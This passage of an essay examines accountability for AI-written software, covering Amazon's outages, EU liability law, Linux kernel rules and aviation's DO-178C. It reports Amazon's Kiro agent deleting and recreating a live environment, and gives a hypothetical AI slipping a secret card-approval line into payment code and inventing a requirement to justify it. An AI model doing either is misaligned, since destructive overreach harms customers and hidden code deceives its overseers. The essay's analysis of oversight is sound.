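All the differences except the last are larger than chance would be likely to produce. The drop in conversation matters for Naur's argument, because colleagues pass on much of a program's theory by talking. People with at least five years' experience reported larger changes overall than newer programmers. They may have lost more, or they may remember more clearly what working without AI was like.

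The survey's participants were volunteers, many recruited through online programming communities, and people can misjudge their own work. Mali and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools in that trial are now old, but the result is still a good reason to treat the survey as evidence of how the work feels rather than how much people understand.

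### Compilers, libraries and explanations on demand

Supporters of indirect control can reply that people have always relied on code they don't understand. Very few of Bun's users have read its code. Bun's maintainers, in turn, rely on the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser and on Rust's compiler. Nobody could write useful software if they had to understand all the code it depends on.

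This reply works well for Bun's users, who can leave it to the maintainers to understand the code, but less well for the maintainers, because everyone else relies on them. A company that uses a library it hasn't read normally expects somebody to understand it well enough to repair it. If the maintainers don't, the users are relying on the AI programmer alone.

Robert Martin and Chlipala both compared AI programmers to compilers, and the comparison fits the port fairly well. The agents started from a complete program in an exact language, translated it file by file and had over a million checks on the result. But a compiler applies the same rules every time, so correcting a fault in it fixes every program compiled afterwards. An agent may translate a pattern correctly in one file and wrongly in another. Sumner made his agents more like a compiler by correcting their shared instructions and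 running the agents again.

The comparison is much weaker for new features. When a compiled program misbehaves, its programmer can almost always find and fix the mistake in the source code without looking at the machine instructions. Requests to an AI programmer usually specify far less than the resulting code does. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* calls the codebase the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with. People who stop reading it therefore have no complete description of the program, unless they write the kind of formal specification that Chlipala wants.

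A better reply is that AI can explain the code when somebody needs to understand it. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool for Claude Code that could help scientists who inherit a program after its developer has left. The tool extracts rules about what the program does and links each rule to the relevant code. After rewriting a program, it runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. It also uses mutation testing to check the tests, and lists the parts of the result that remain unproved. Explanations like these are more useful than a fluent summary because people can test them.

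When software can safely fail, this probably answers much of the worry about understanding it. Ewerlöf (2026), a reliability engineer, accepts in the sceptical essay *Coding is NOT solved* that people needn't read the code of personal tools and prototypes, but insists that in finance or healthcare nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand. The bank could ask an AI to explain how its payment program handles duplicate requests, but it would still need someone who could tell whether the answer was right, particularly during a failure the AI had caused or couldn't fix.

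Explanations on demand also depend on someone asking the right question. Claude could probably have explained at any time that the limit of 64 in Bun's filename code was a placeholder, but nobody had a reason to ask until real projects ran into it.

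## Amazon's outages and the law on who answers for faulty software

Responsibility for the faults that agents introduced into Bun was clear, because Sumner had run the port himself. A series of failures at Amazon between December 2025 and March 2026 caused much more argument. The press linked them to AI coding tools, while Amazon mostly blamed mistakes by its engineers.

### Thirteen hours in December

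Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other businesses. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS tool that shows customers what they are spending, stopped working for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change the system, and that Kiro had then decided to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the live software and settings it was working on. A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire compared the newspaper's story with Amazon's reply.

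Amazon published a rebuttal within a day. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said no customer had contacted it about the outage. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

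Both accounts may be true. According to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a story from The Verge, Kiro normally needs two people's approval before it makes a change. This time it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which allowed more than anyone expected. If so, the outage happened because a person gave Kiro too much access and Kiro used it badly.

Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to The Decoder. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but most experienced engineers would have tried a less drastic repair first. Amazon also says it has seen no compelling evidence that such incidents are more common with AI tools. It has given outsiders no data to check this, according to a Register story reproduced in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

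Afterwards, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

### Lost orders in March

The later failures hit Amazon's shopping website, which had four incidents of the most severe kind in one week. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on Amazon's internal documents, gives figures for two of them.

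| | December 2025 | 2 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Cost Explorer stopped working in one region | Checkout showed wrong delivery times | Customers couldn't check out or see prices and account details |
| Length | 13 hours | Not reported | Nearly six hours |
| Orders lost | Not applicable | About 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Cause, according to press reports | Kiro deleted a live environment | Partly Q, an AI coding assistant | Somebody released a change without the formal approval process |

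Amazon said that only one of the March incidents involved AI tools, presumably the one on 2 March. An engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems had let the engineer's mistake do more damage than it should have.

The internal documents gave AI a larger role. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. Somebody removed a reference to such changes before the meeting, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was a cover-up or a correction. But based on the reported causes, the largest failure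 happened because people skipped a check, whether or not AI was involved.

The press and Amazon also disagree about whether the company has a new sign-off rule. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers had to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. Yet NDTV described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of Amazon's most important systems. Two people had to review each change, engineers had to document it, and an automatic system checked it against the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

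These reports are consistent if the reset covered every change to the critical systems, whether a person or AI wrote it, because Amazon could then truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. A general rule was also the better response to the failures. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that some occurred because a requirement for two people to authorise a change was missing or somebody had bypassed it. Amazon therefore temporarily strengthened direct human control where a failure would hurt customers most, while Treadwell promised more lasting safeguards, some automatic and some using AI agents.

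### Gaps, crumple zones and control

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine learns its own rules from experience, nobody can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that blaming the maker or operator would then be unfair, so nobody would be responsible for some harms.

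Kiro seems to fit this description, since no engineer could have predicted exactly what it would do. But a responsibility gap also requires that nobody could reasonably have limited the harm. To limit it, the engineers only had to know that an agent with permission to delete a live environment might delete it, and the senior employee's word "foreseeable" suggests that at least some of them knew this.

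The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite danger in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and much of the blame fell on pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

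Amazon's phrase "user error" could have this effect. Amazon sells Kiro, so it would rather customers blame an engineer than the product. But its remedies included compulsory peer review, which suggests that its procedures had relied too much on one person and that the engineer was only part of the problem. Elish's idea wouldn't apply, though, if the engineer knowingly set the permissions too wide and left Kiro unattended. Amazon hasn't published enough detail to show whether this happened.

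Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to avoid both problems in 2018. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons and cars. They argued that people have *meaningful human control* over a system when it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

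According to the reported account, Kiro failed the tracking condition. Customers were using the environment, so the engineers had a good reason not to delete it, but that reason didn't affect what Kiro did. In March, the AI tool relied on an outdated wiki. The tracing condition may also have failed in the December outage, because nobody seems to have realised how much Kiro could do with its operator's permissions.

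Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An agent that cannot delete a live system without a backup might meet both conditions better than one whose plans a tired engineer approves without reading. Approval helps with tracing only if the person approving understands the plan.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December

The law can require someone to pay for an injury without settling who was morally to blame. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and imposes *strict liability*, which means a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

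A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its version in October, but that Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. People injured in Austria may at first have to rely on the old law.

The new rules treat software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the seller's computers. A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it or sells it under its own name. It therefore can't avoid liability on the grounds that an AI wrote the code. Free, open-source software that people develop outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in it. If the new rules had applied at the time, they could have exempted OpenSSL's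 volunteers but not the companies that relied on their work.

The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. This rule probably wouldn't make Anthropic or OpenAI liable for every fault in the code their models write. A coding agent that finishes its work before the product goes on sale resembles a compiler, which is a tool rather than a component. If the product keeps sending requests to an AI model while customers use it, the model's provider is much more likely to count as a component manufacturer.

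A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can learn after release and how secure it is against attack. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This bears directly on Matthias's argument because it means that someone has to pay, though it doesn't show that the manufacturer was morally at fault.

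Injured people normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside someone else's software. The Directive helps in two ways. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and to present it in a form that people can understand. The court must also presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

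- The company fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

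A company can also defend itself by showing, for example, that complying with the law caused the defect, or that the defect arose after the product went on sale. The second defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, updates or missing security updates under the manufacturer's control. A company may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although countries can restrict this defence. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. This defence should become harder to use as AI gets better at finding faults, because a company will struggle to argue that a flaw was undiscoverable if a widely available model would have found it quickly.

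### A shop's lost sales and a patient's injury

Suppose a small online shop buys checkout software from a company whose AI agents wrote it, and nobody at the company has read the code. An update stops customers from paying for six hours. The shop usually takes 200 orders an hour and makes €15 on each, so it loses €18,000.

The shop can't claim under the Directive because only people can, not companies. Even a person who owned the shop directly couldn't claim for lost profit alone. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It excludes purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination, unless they follow from damage it covers. The shop has to rely on its contract, which may offer only a refund of that day's fee.

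For the same reason, the Directive wouldn't help the bank if its payment program approved a request for −£50 and lost money, or honest customers if the program embarrassed them at the till. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The Directive doesn't change that, because it covers harm to people but not lost money.

Suppose a company sells insulin pumps and its AI agents rewrite the code that calculates doses. After an update, a pump gives a patient 5 units of insulin instead of 0.5. The patient collapses, spends a week in hospital and loses a month's wages.

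The patient can claim for the injury and lost wages, and for pain and suffering if national law allows it. A tenfold overdose in ordinary use is an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes that the pump was defective. Dangerously low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court also presumes that the defect caused the collapse. The company can't argue that the pump was safe when it left the factory, because the fault came from its own update. It would have to prove that even the best available methods couldn't have revealed the error. That seems hopeless, because a simple comparison of the old and new doses would have revealed it.

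| | The shop | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | €18,000 in profit | Health and wages |
| Covered by the Directive | No | Yes |
| Must prove carelessness | Depends on the contract and national law | No |
| Can the seller's terms exclude the claim? | Often | Never |
| Time limit | Depends on national law | Three years from learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, and normally ten years from the product's release |

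The excluded losses affect how carefully companies check their code. Suppose an extra check costs *c* a year, lowers the yearly chance of an outage by *q*, and an outage would cost customers *H*. The check is worth buying for everyone together if *qH* > *c*. But a seller that has to pay only a share *r* of the harm saves money only if

*rqH* > *c*

If the check costs €50,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a €10 million outage from 2% to 1%, it prevents €100,000 of expected harm a year. A seller that would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm saves €10,000, so its liability gives it no reason to buy the check. It may still buy the check to keep its customers, which is presumably why Amazon slowed down changes to its website. The patient's case is different because the pump maker has to pay for the whole injury.

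### A duty to repair

Strict liability makes a company pay after somebody gets hurt, but doesn't force it to fix the product. The Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm that results from missing security updates, but its preamble makes clear that it doesn't oblige them to supply any. The duty to supply updates comes from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network.

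Under the Act, manufacturers must assess the security risks of a product, design it to limit them, and release it without any known flaw that attackers could exploit. They must test its security regularly and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also keep technical documents that show the authorities how they did this. These duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

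The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's *Aktiv ausgenutzte Schwachstellen* (2026) describes its three stages. A company has to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its software, send a fuller report within 72 hours of learning of it, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A company that doesn't understand its code could send the first warning but would struggle with the two reports, which have to cover the nature of the flaw and what the company has done about it.

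The Act doesn't require a person to read the code. AI agents could carry out the required tests and reviews, as long as the company can show that these are effective. The Act excludes medical devices because they have their own safety rules, so it wouldn't cover the insulin pump.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on product liability. State courts have developed most of the rules, and they disagree about whether software is a product. An influential 1998 summary of the law defines products mainly as physical objects but allows courts to include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's death. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about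 the ideas its chatbot expressed.

The shop would probably do no better in America. Under the *economic loss rule*, a buyer usually can't bring a product liability claim for purely financial losses and has to rely on the contract instead. Sellers commonly use the contract to disclaim most of their responsibility, and courts usually enforce such terms between businesses.

In the United States, the patient's position would be less certain than in Europe. A coding error affects every copy of a program, so a court would probably treat it as a design defect. In many states, the patient would then have to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which should be easy if the previous version gave the right dose. The patient could also demand extensive evidence from the other side before trial. But if federal regulators had approved the pump through their strictest procedure, the patient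 might have no claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that this approval blocks many claims under state law.

### Does no legal framework fit?

The Stanford Law School essay on StrongDM's software factory argues that "No regulatory framework addresses this mode of production at all." According to the essay, nobody knows who is liable when code that no person has reviewed fails, or what a seller should disclose about how agents made the software. It adds that sellers still use contracts from when people wrote and checked the code.

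The essay lists three parties who might be liable: the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose AI wrote the code, and the company that sold the product. For injuries in Europe, the Directive holds the seller liable as the manufacturer. Strict liability depends on whether the pump was safe, regardless of whether anyone read its code, so it is an exception to the essay's argument that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. Software like StrongDM's, which controls access to sensitive systems, is on the Cyber Resilience Act's list of important products and so must undergo a stricter assessment.

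The essay is more convincing about disclosure. European courts can order a company to explain its software after an injury, and regulators can demand its technical documents, but neither power helps a customer decide whether to buy. A hospital could receive a complete and honest description of a software factory and still not know whether to trust it, because there is still no agreed standard for a satisfaction score or for the independence of AI testers.

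The Directive voids any contract term that would limit a company's liability for a person's injury, but lets sellers keep their disclaimers for most business losses. If a fault in access software let a stranger delete a company's payroll records, the company would have no claim under the Directive and would have to rely on its contract with the seller.

So the claim that no framework fits is wrong about injuries in Europe but largely right about financial losses between businesses, the kind of loss most customers of a company like StrongDM would suffer. The essay suggests that sellers could promise a certain satisfaction score or quality of testing, and pay if they miss it. Nobody had done so when the essay appeared. Insurers could not price the risk, and investors would see such a promise as an unnecessary cost. Published failure rates would help with both problems, since insurers need them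 to set premiums.

European politicians disagree about whether to fill the remaining gaps. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which aren't yet in force.

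### Paying, repairing and explaining

None of the European rules described here makes accountability depend on a person having read the code beforehand. An organisation is usually better able than a person to pay compensation. Neither the engineer who gave Kiro too much access nor a reviewer could have paid for 6.3 million lost orders.

Requiring a person's signature can make accountability worse. Suppose a senior engineer has to approve the work of six junior engineers, each of whom uses AI to produce 1,000 lines of code a day. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, careful reading would take 15 to 30 hours a day. The senior engineer would have to approve most of the code unread and would then be the obvious person to blame when it failed, which is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The Linux kernel's maintainers hold the person who submits AI-written code responsible for it, but that works only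 if the person has time to understand the code.

But the organisation that pays for the damage must also understand its software. The Stanford essay's main warning is that agent-written software will fail and nobody will know why or how to fix it, because people stopped reading code years earlier. If the failure stops a hospital's pumps, compensation won't restart them. Compensation is also worth little if the company is bankrupt, and the Directive then lets each country decide whether to compensate victims in some other way. A company that can pay but can't explain its software also fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because nobody there understands what the system can do.

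People can explain and repair faulty software without having read every line in advance, but they need good records, access to the code and the ability to follow both. After the 5 March outage, Amazon's engineers had to find out which change had caused it and who had released that change. A record of every change would have helped them more than one engineer's memory of having read the code. The formal process that somebody skipped was meant to produce such a record.

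An organisation also has to decide who is responsible for what. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving independent assurance that the process is sound. The people who hold these responsibilities must also have enough staff, money, computing power and information. A bank could divide responsibility for its payment program in the same way. One manager would own the decision to release it, a separate team would check the evidence, and engineers would monitor the program in use and have the authority to switch it off.

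The bank could test whether these engineers can cope with a failure, which their job titles alone wouldn't show, by planting a fault in a copy of the program and asking them to explain and repair it without the AI that wrote the code. If they couldn't, the bank would learn before its customers did that it was unable to fix a failure, even if it could pay for one.

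## Rules on who must approve a change, from the Linux kernel to aircraft

Naming an owner for each release leaves open what that person must do before approving it. Linux kernel maintainers require a person to review and sign every change. Osmani would let the owner decide how much of the code to read. Aviation regulators expect developers to decide in advance how much checking to do, based on how much harm a failure could cause.

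### Signing for a change to Linux

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and every Android phone. Contributors email their changes, known as patches, to the maintainers. Whoever writes a patch adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, and so does each maintainer who passes the patch on.

Anyone who signs a change agrees to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*. The signer certifies that they created at least part of the contribution, based it on earlier work with a suitable licence, or received it from somebody who certified one of these things. The certificate covers where the code came from and whether the signer may submit it, but not whether the code works.

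*AI Coding Assistants*, a separate document in the Linux kernel documentation, requires the person who submits a patch to review all its AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent must not sign the patch, because only humans can legally certify a patch's origin. An AI that looks for bugs must try to reproduce each one, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't test. It must never send anything itself. People therefore keep direct control of every patch, at level 3 or below on Shapiro's scale.

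Contributors also used to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule followed a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch and that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed that the tag stop naming particular models because the names gave AI companies free advertising. Corbet added that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches.

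About 30 leading kernel developers agreed to drop the tag disclosing AI use at a meeting in Prague on 8 October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle (about 10%) carried it. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now used language models. If 90% of changes also involved AI, then AI helped with 80 of every 90 untagged changes, and a reviewer could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

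Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others feared a backlash against people who used AI. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, worried that a compulsory tag might scare people away from AI tools. He expects contributors to "understand what they are doing", whichever tools they use, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

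Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, and those at the meeting suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), one developer said this information helps in deciding how to review a patch and how urgently. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that the kernel's more general guidelines on generated content would remain unchanged. They apply whenever a tool, rather than one of the people who signed, created a meaningful part of a contribution.

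LPAR's post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused it. The complaint is fair, because a cover letter isn't part of the permanent record attached to the code. But a tag couldn't have shown this either, because most AI users left it out.

The post also argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel people wrote, its licence will become unenforceable in the United States, where AI output has no copyright. That goes too far, because people wrote the kernel for three decades before AI could help, and their copyright in that code remains.

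### Places that refuse AI-written code

Most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). An early example is Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, whose council voted in April 2024 to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics.

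Such a ban spares reviewers large numbers of careless patches, but it has the same weakness as the kernel's tag, because dishonest contributors may ignore it. It also excludes good patches. If an AI finds a serious flaw and writes a correct fix, the project has to ignore the fix or ask somebody to write it again.

The kernel has a narrower ban for a different reason. Its "staging" directory holds drivers (programs that operate hardware) that aren't yet good enough for the main kernel. In August 2026 its maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, announced that he would reject AI-written patches there unless they fixed confirmed vulnerabilities. A Russian news report, *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), explains that maintainers deliberately leave easy jobs there for beginners to learn from, even though automatic tools could already have done much of the work.

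The staging rule addresses Bainbridge's problem of operators who lose the skill they need in an emergency. The kernel's rule on signatures works only if people can understand the patches they sign, and the staging rule preserves one of the places where they learn to do so. It does little harm, because the code there is unfinished and an AI can still fix dangerous flaws.

### Owning the decision to ship

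In his September 2026 essay, Osmani argues that every change still needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that careful reading is only one way to review. In his view, AI agents can do most of the reviewing for ordinary changes, and people and agents can share it for sensitive ones.

He thinks every industry will stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code. How soon depends on how expensive it is to check code that nobody has read and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. A web company can test a new page automatically and restore the old one within minutes, so it can stop reading its code early. A maker of medical implants has much more expensive tests and may be unable to undo the harm.

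Osmani doesn't think catching bugs was ever the main use of code review. He cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which developers named finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. In the rest, people taught one another, shared background, suggested better approaches or maintained the team's habits. A company that replaces its reviewers with a machine that finds bugs needs another way to do these things.

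Automatic reviewers find bugs. Osmani reports that one examines nearly every change at Anthropic, and that engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The reviewer cannot approve changes, so a person still does that and decides how closely to examine them.

An automatic reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss many faults. When Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, it found that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of them. That is a large benefit for little human effort, but about two-thirds of the bugs would still have reached users. People had missed these bugs too, and Osmani suspects that code that fails in use often looks fine during review.

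Osmani acknowledges that he helps build a tool that writes code, so he has an interest in people reading less code. His proposal also leaves a lot to the owner's judgement, and an owner with a deadline has a reason to underestimate how hard a failure would be to undo. The bank could avoid this by having people outside the project classify its changes before work begins, roughly as aviation does.

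### How aviation sets the amount of checking

DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept it as a way to show that such software is safe enough. Engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed. The answer determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. One objective is to show that the code complies with the detailed requirements.

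| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with possible injuries and much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

A check is independent if someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, does it. Neither guarantees the deeper independence in which author and checker make different mistakes.

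Developers must also keep records that link each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. These records help them find missing features and suspicious code that no requirement calls for. Suppose an AI programmer adds a line to the payment program that approves one secret card number. Tests based on the requirements would never run that line. At level C and above, developers must measure which lines these tests run, so they would find it and have to remove or explain it. If the AI also wrote the detailed requirements, it could invent one to justify the line, but the standard requires developers to send requirements with no higher-level source to the people who assess safety.

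The tests become more demanding at higher levels. Suppose the bank has corrected its program to approve a payment when *a* > 0 and *a* ≤ *b*, and the account holds £100. At level B, the tests must produce both an approval and a refusal, which requests for £80 and £120 would do. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. This requires a third test, such as a request for −£50, which only the first condition stops. But like mutation testing, even level A testing could miss the original mistake if nobody had thought to require a positive amount.

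Aircraft have crashed because their software's requirements were wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control function repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software broadly met its requirements. Boeing hadn't classified a false activation as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. A developer can meet every objective for a level that was wrongly chosen.

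Before these crashes, the National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) warned that software's complexity and use were growing faster than its dependability. Daniel Jackson, the MIT researcher who designs software around concepts, chaired the committee that wrote it. The committee wanted developers to state explicitly what a system would do and support those claims with direct evidence, instead of relying mainly on having followed a good process.

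### When a tool needs its own approval

Under DO-178C, a tool must be *qualified*, meaning shown to be reliable enough for the job, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. A tool that writes level A code can put a fault into the aircraft, so its developers have to meet standards almost as strict as those for level A software. The standards are normally much less strict for a tool that only checks code, because it can miss a fault but can't introduce one.

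Some older code generators have passed the strictest form of qualification. SCADE, for example, turns precise diagrams of a control system into C code, and Airbus has used it for flight controls. Engineers review the diagrams and can skip much of the usual review of the C code. This resembles Chlipala's idea of controlling software through its specification.

Osmani thinks nobody can certify AI programmers in this way, because they don't reliably give the same answer twice. But repeatability wouldn't be enough, because a model could produce the same wrong code every time. Engineers can test SCADE against its exact rules for translating each diagram, but nobody has comparable rules for translating English requests into code.

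A manufacturer can still use an AI programmer without qualifying it, as long as engineers verify all the AI's output as thoroughly as human work. Formal proof may make this easier, because a supplement to DO-178C lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. An unqualified AI could then write both the code and the proof, and the manufacturer would need to qualify only the small proof checker. Engineers would still have to review the specification and run tests on the aircraft's real processor.

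Aviation regulators have so far focused on AI that operates inside aviation systems, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for such AI in 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance in November 2025 and consulted the industry on it into early 2026. Neither document makes conventional code easier to approve if a language model wrote it, so such code still has to meet the usual objectives.

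### Three changes under three sets of rules

An AI programmer might move the search box on a shop's website, make a bank's payment program count an agreed overdraft as money in the account, or change the timing of a pacemaker. A pacemaker set to a minimum of 60 beats a minute waits up to one second after each heartbeat and sends an electrical pulse if the heart hasn't beaten by itself. If it waits too long, the patient may faint. A pulse at the wrong moment can occasionally set off a dangerous heart rhythm.

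Not all of these rules were written for changes like those in the table. Medical software has its own standard, IEC 62304, which also sets requirements according to possible harm. DO-178C ranks danger to aircraft and people, so a bank would need a similar scale that included financial harm. In the table, the page layout counts as level E, the payment rule as level C and the pacemaker as level A. The Osmani column applies his two costs to these examples, which he doesn't discuss.

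| What a person must still do | Linux kernel's rules | Osmani's proposal | DO-178C's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page layout | Review all the AI's code and sign for it | Own the decision to ship, and rely on automatic checks | Confirm that a failure could do no harm |
| Payment rule | The same | Own the decision, and look closely at the code that moves money | Approve the requirement, link it to code and tests, and have somebody else check some of the evidence |
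| Pacemaker timing | The same | Own the decision, and read the code carefully unless other evidence is equally good | Meet the strictest test requirements, with many more independent checks, and verify everything an unqualified AI wrote |

The kernel's formal rule requires one person to review and sign a change. That is more than the search box needs, but it may not be enough for the pacemaker, because the rule doesn't specify which tests to run. Kernel maintainers examine risky patches more closely, but they decide this case by case.

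Osmani's approach and DO-178C both call for more checking when a failure would be more dangerous. The main difference is that aviation rules set the amount of checking before anyone writes the code, and require a record that outsiders can inspect. That costs far too much for a search box but seems reasonable for a pacemaker. For the payment rule, the bank could set a minimum amount of checking in advance and let the owner add more.

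The type of change is a poor guide to its danger, so somebody has to consider what people use the software for. Moving a box on a web page is usually harmless, but if doctors use the page to set a pacemaker's timing, the new layout could hide the last digit of a setting such as 1,000.

### Approval without scrutiny

All three approaches fail if the person approving a change doesn't examine it. Osmani describes an engineer, two weeks into a job at a large company, who wrote about spending whole days pressing Enter on code that nobody reads. More than eight million people saw the post. One engineer's account can't show how common this is, but unread approvals become more likely as the amount of code grows. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

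The kernel's maintainers are under similar pressure. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports a record 19,671 commits for the new version. One person spending ten minutes on each would need about 82 working weeks. Many maintainers share the work, but ten minutes is very little time to understand a difficult change.

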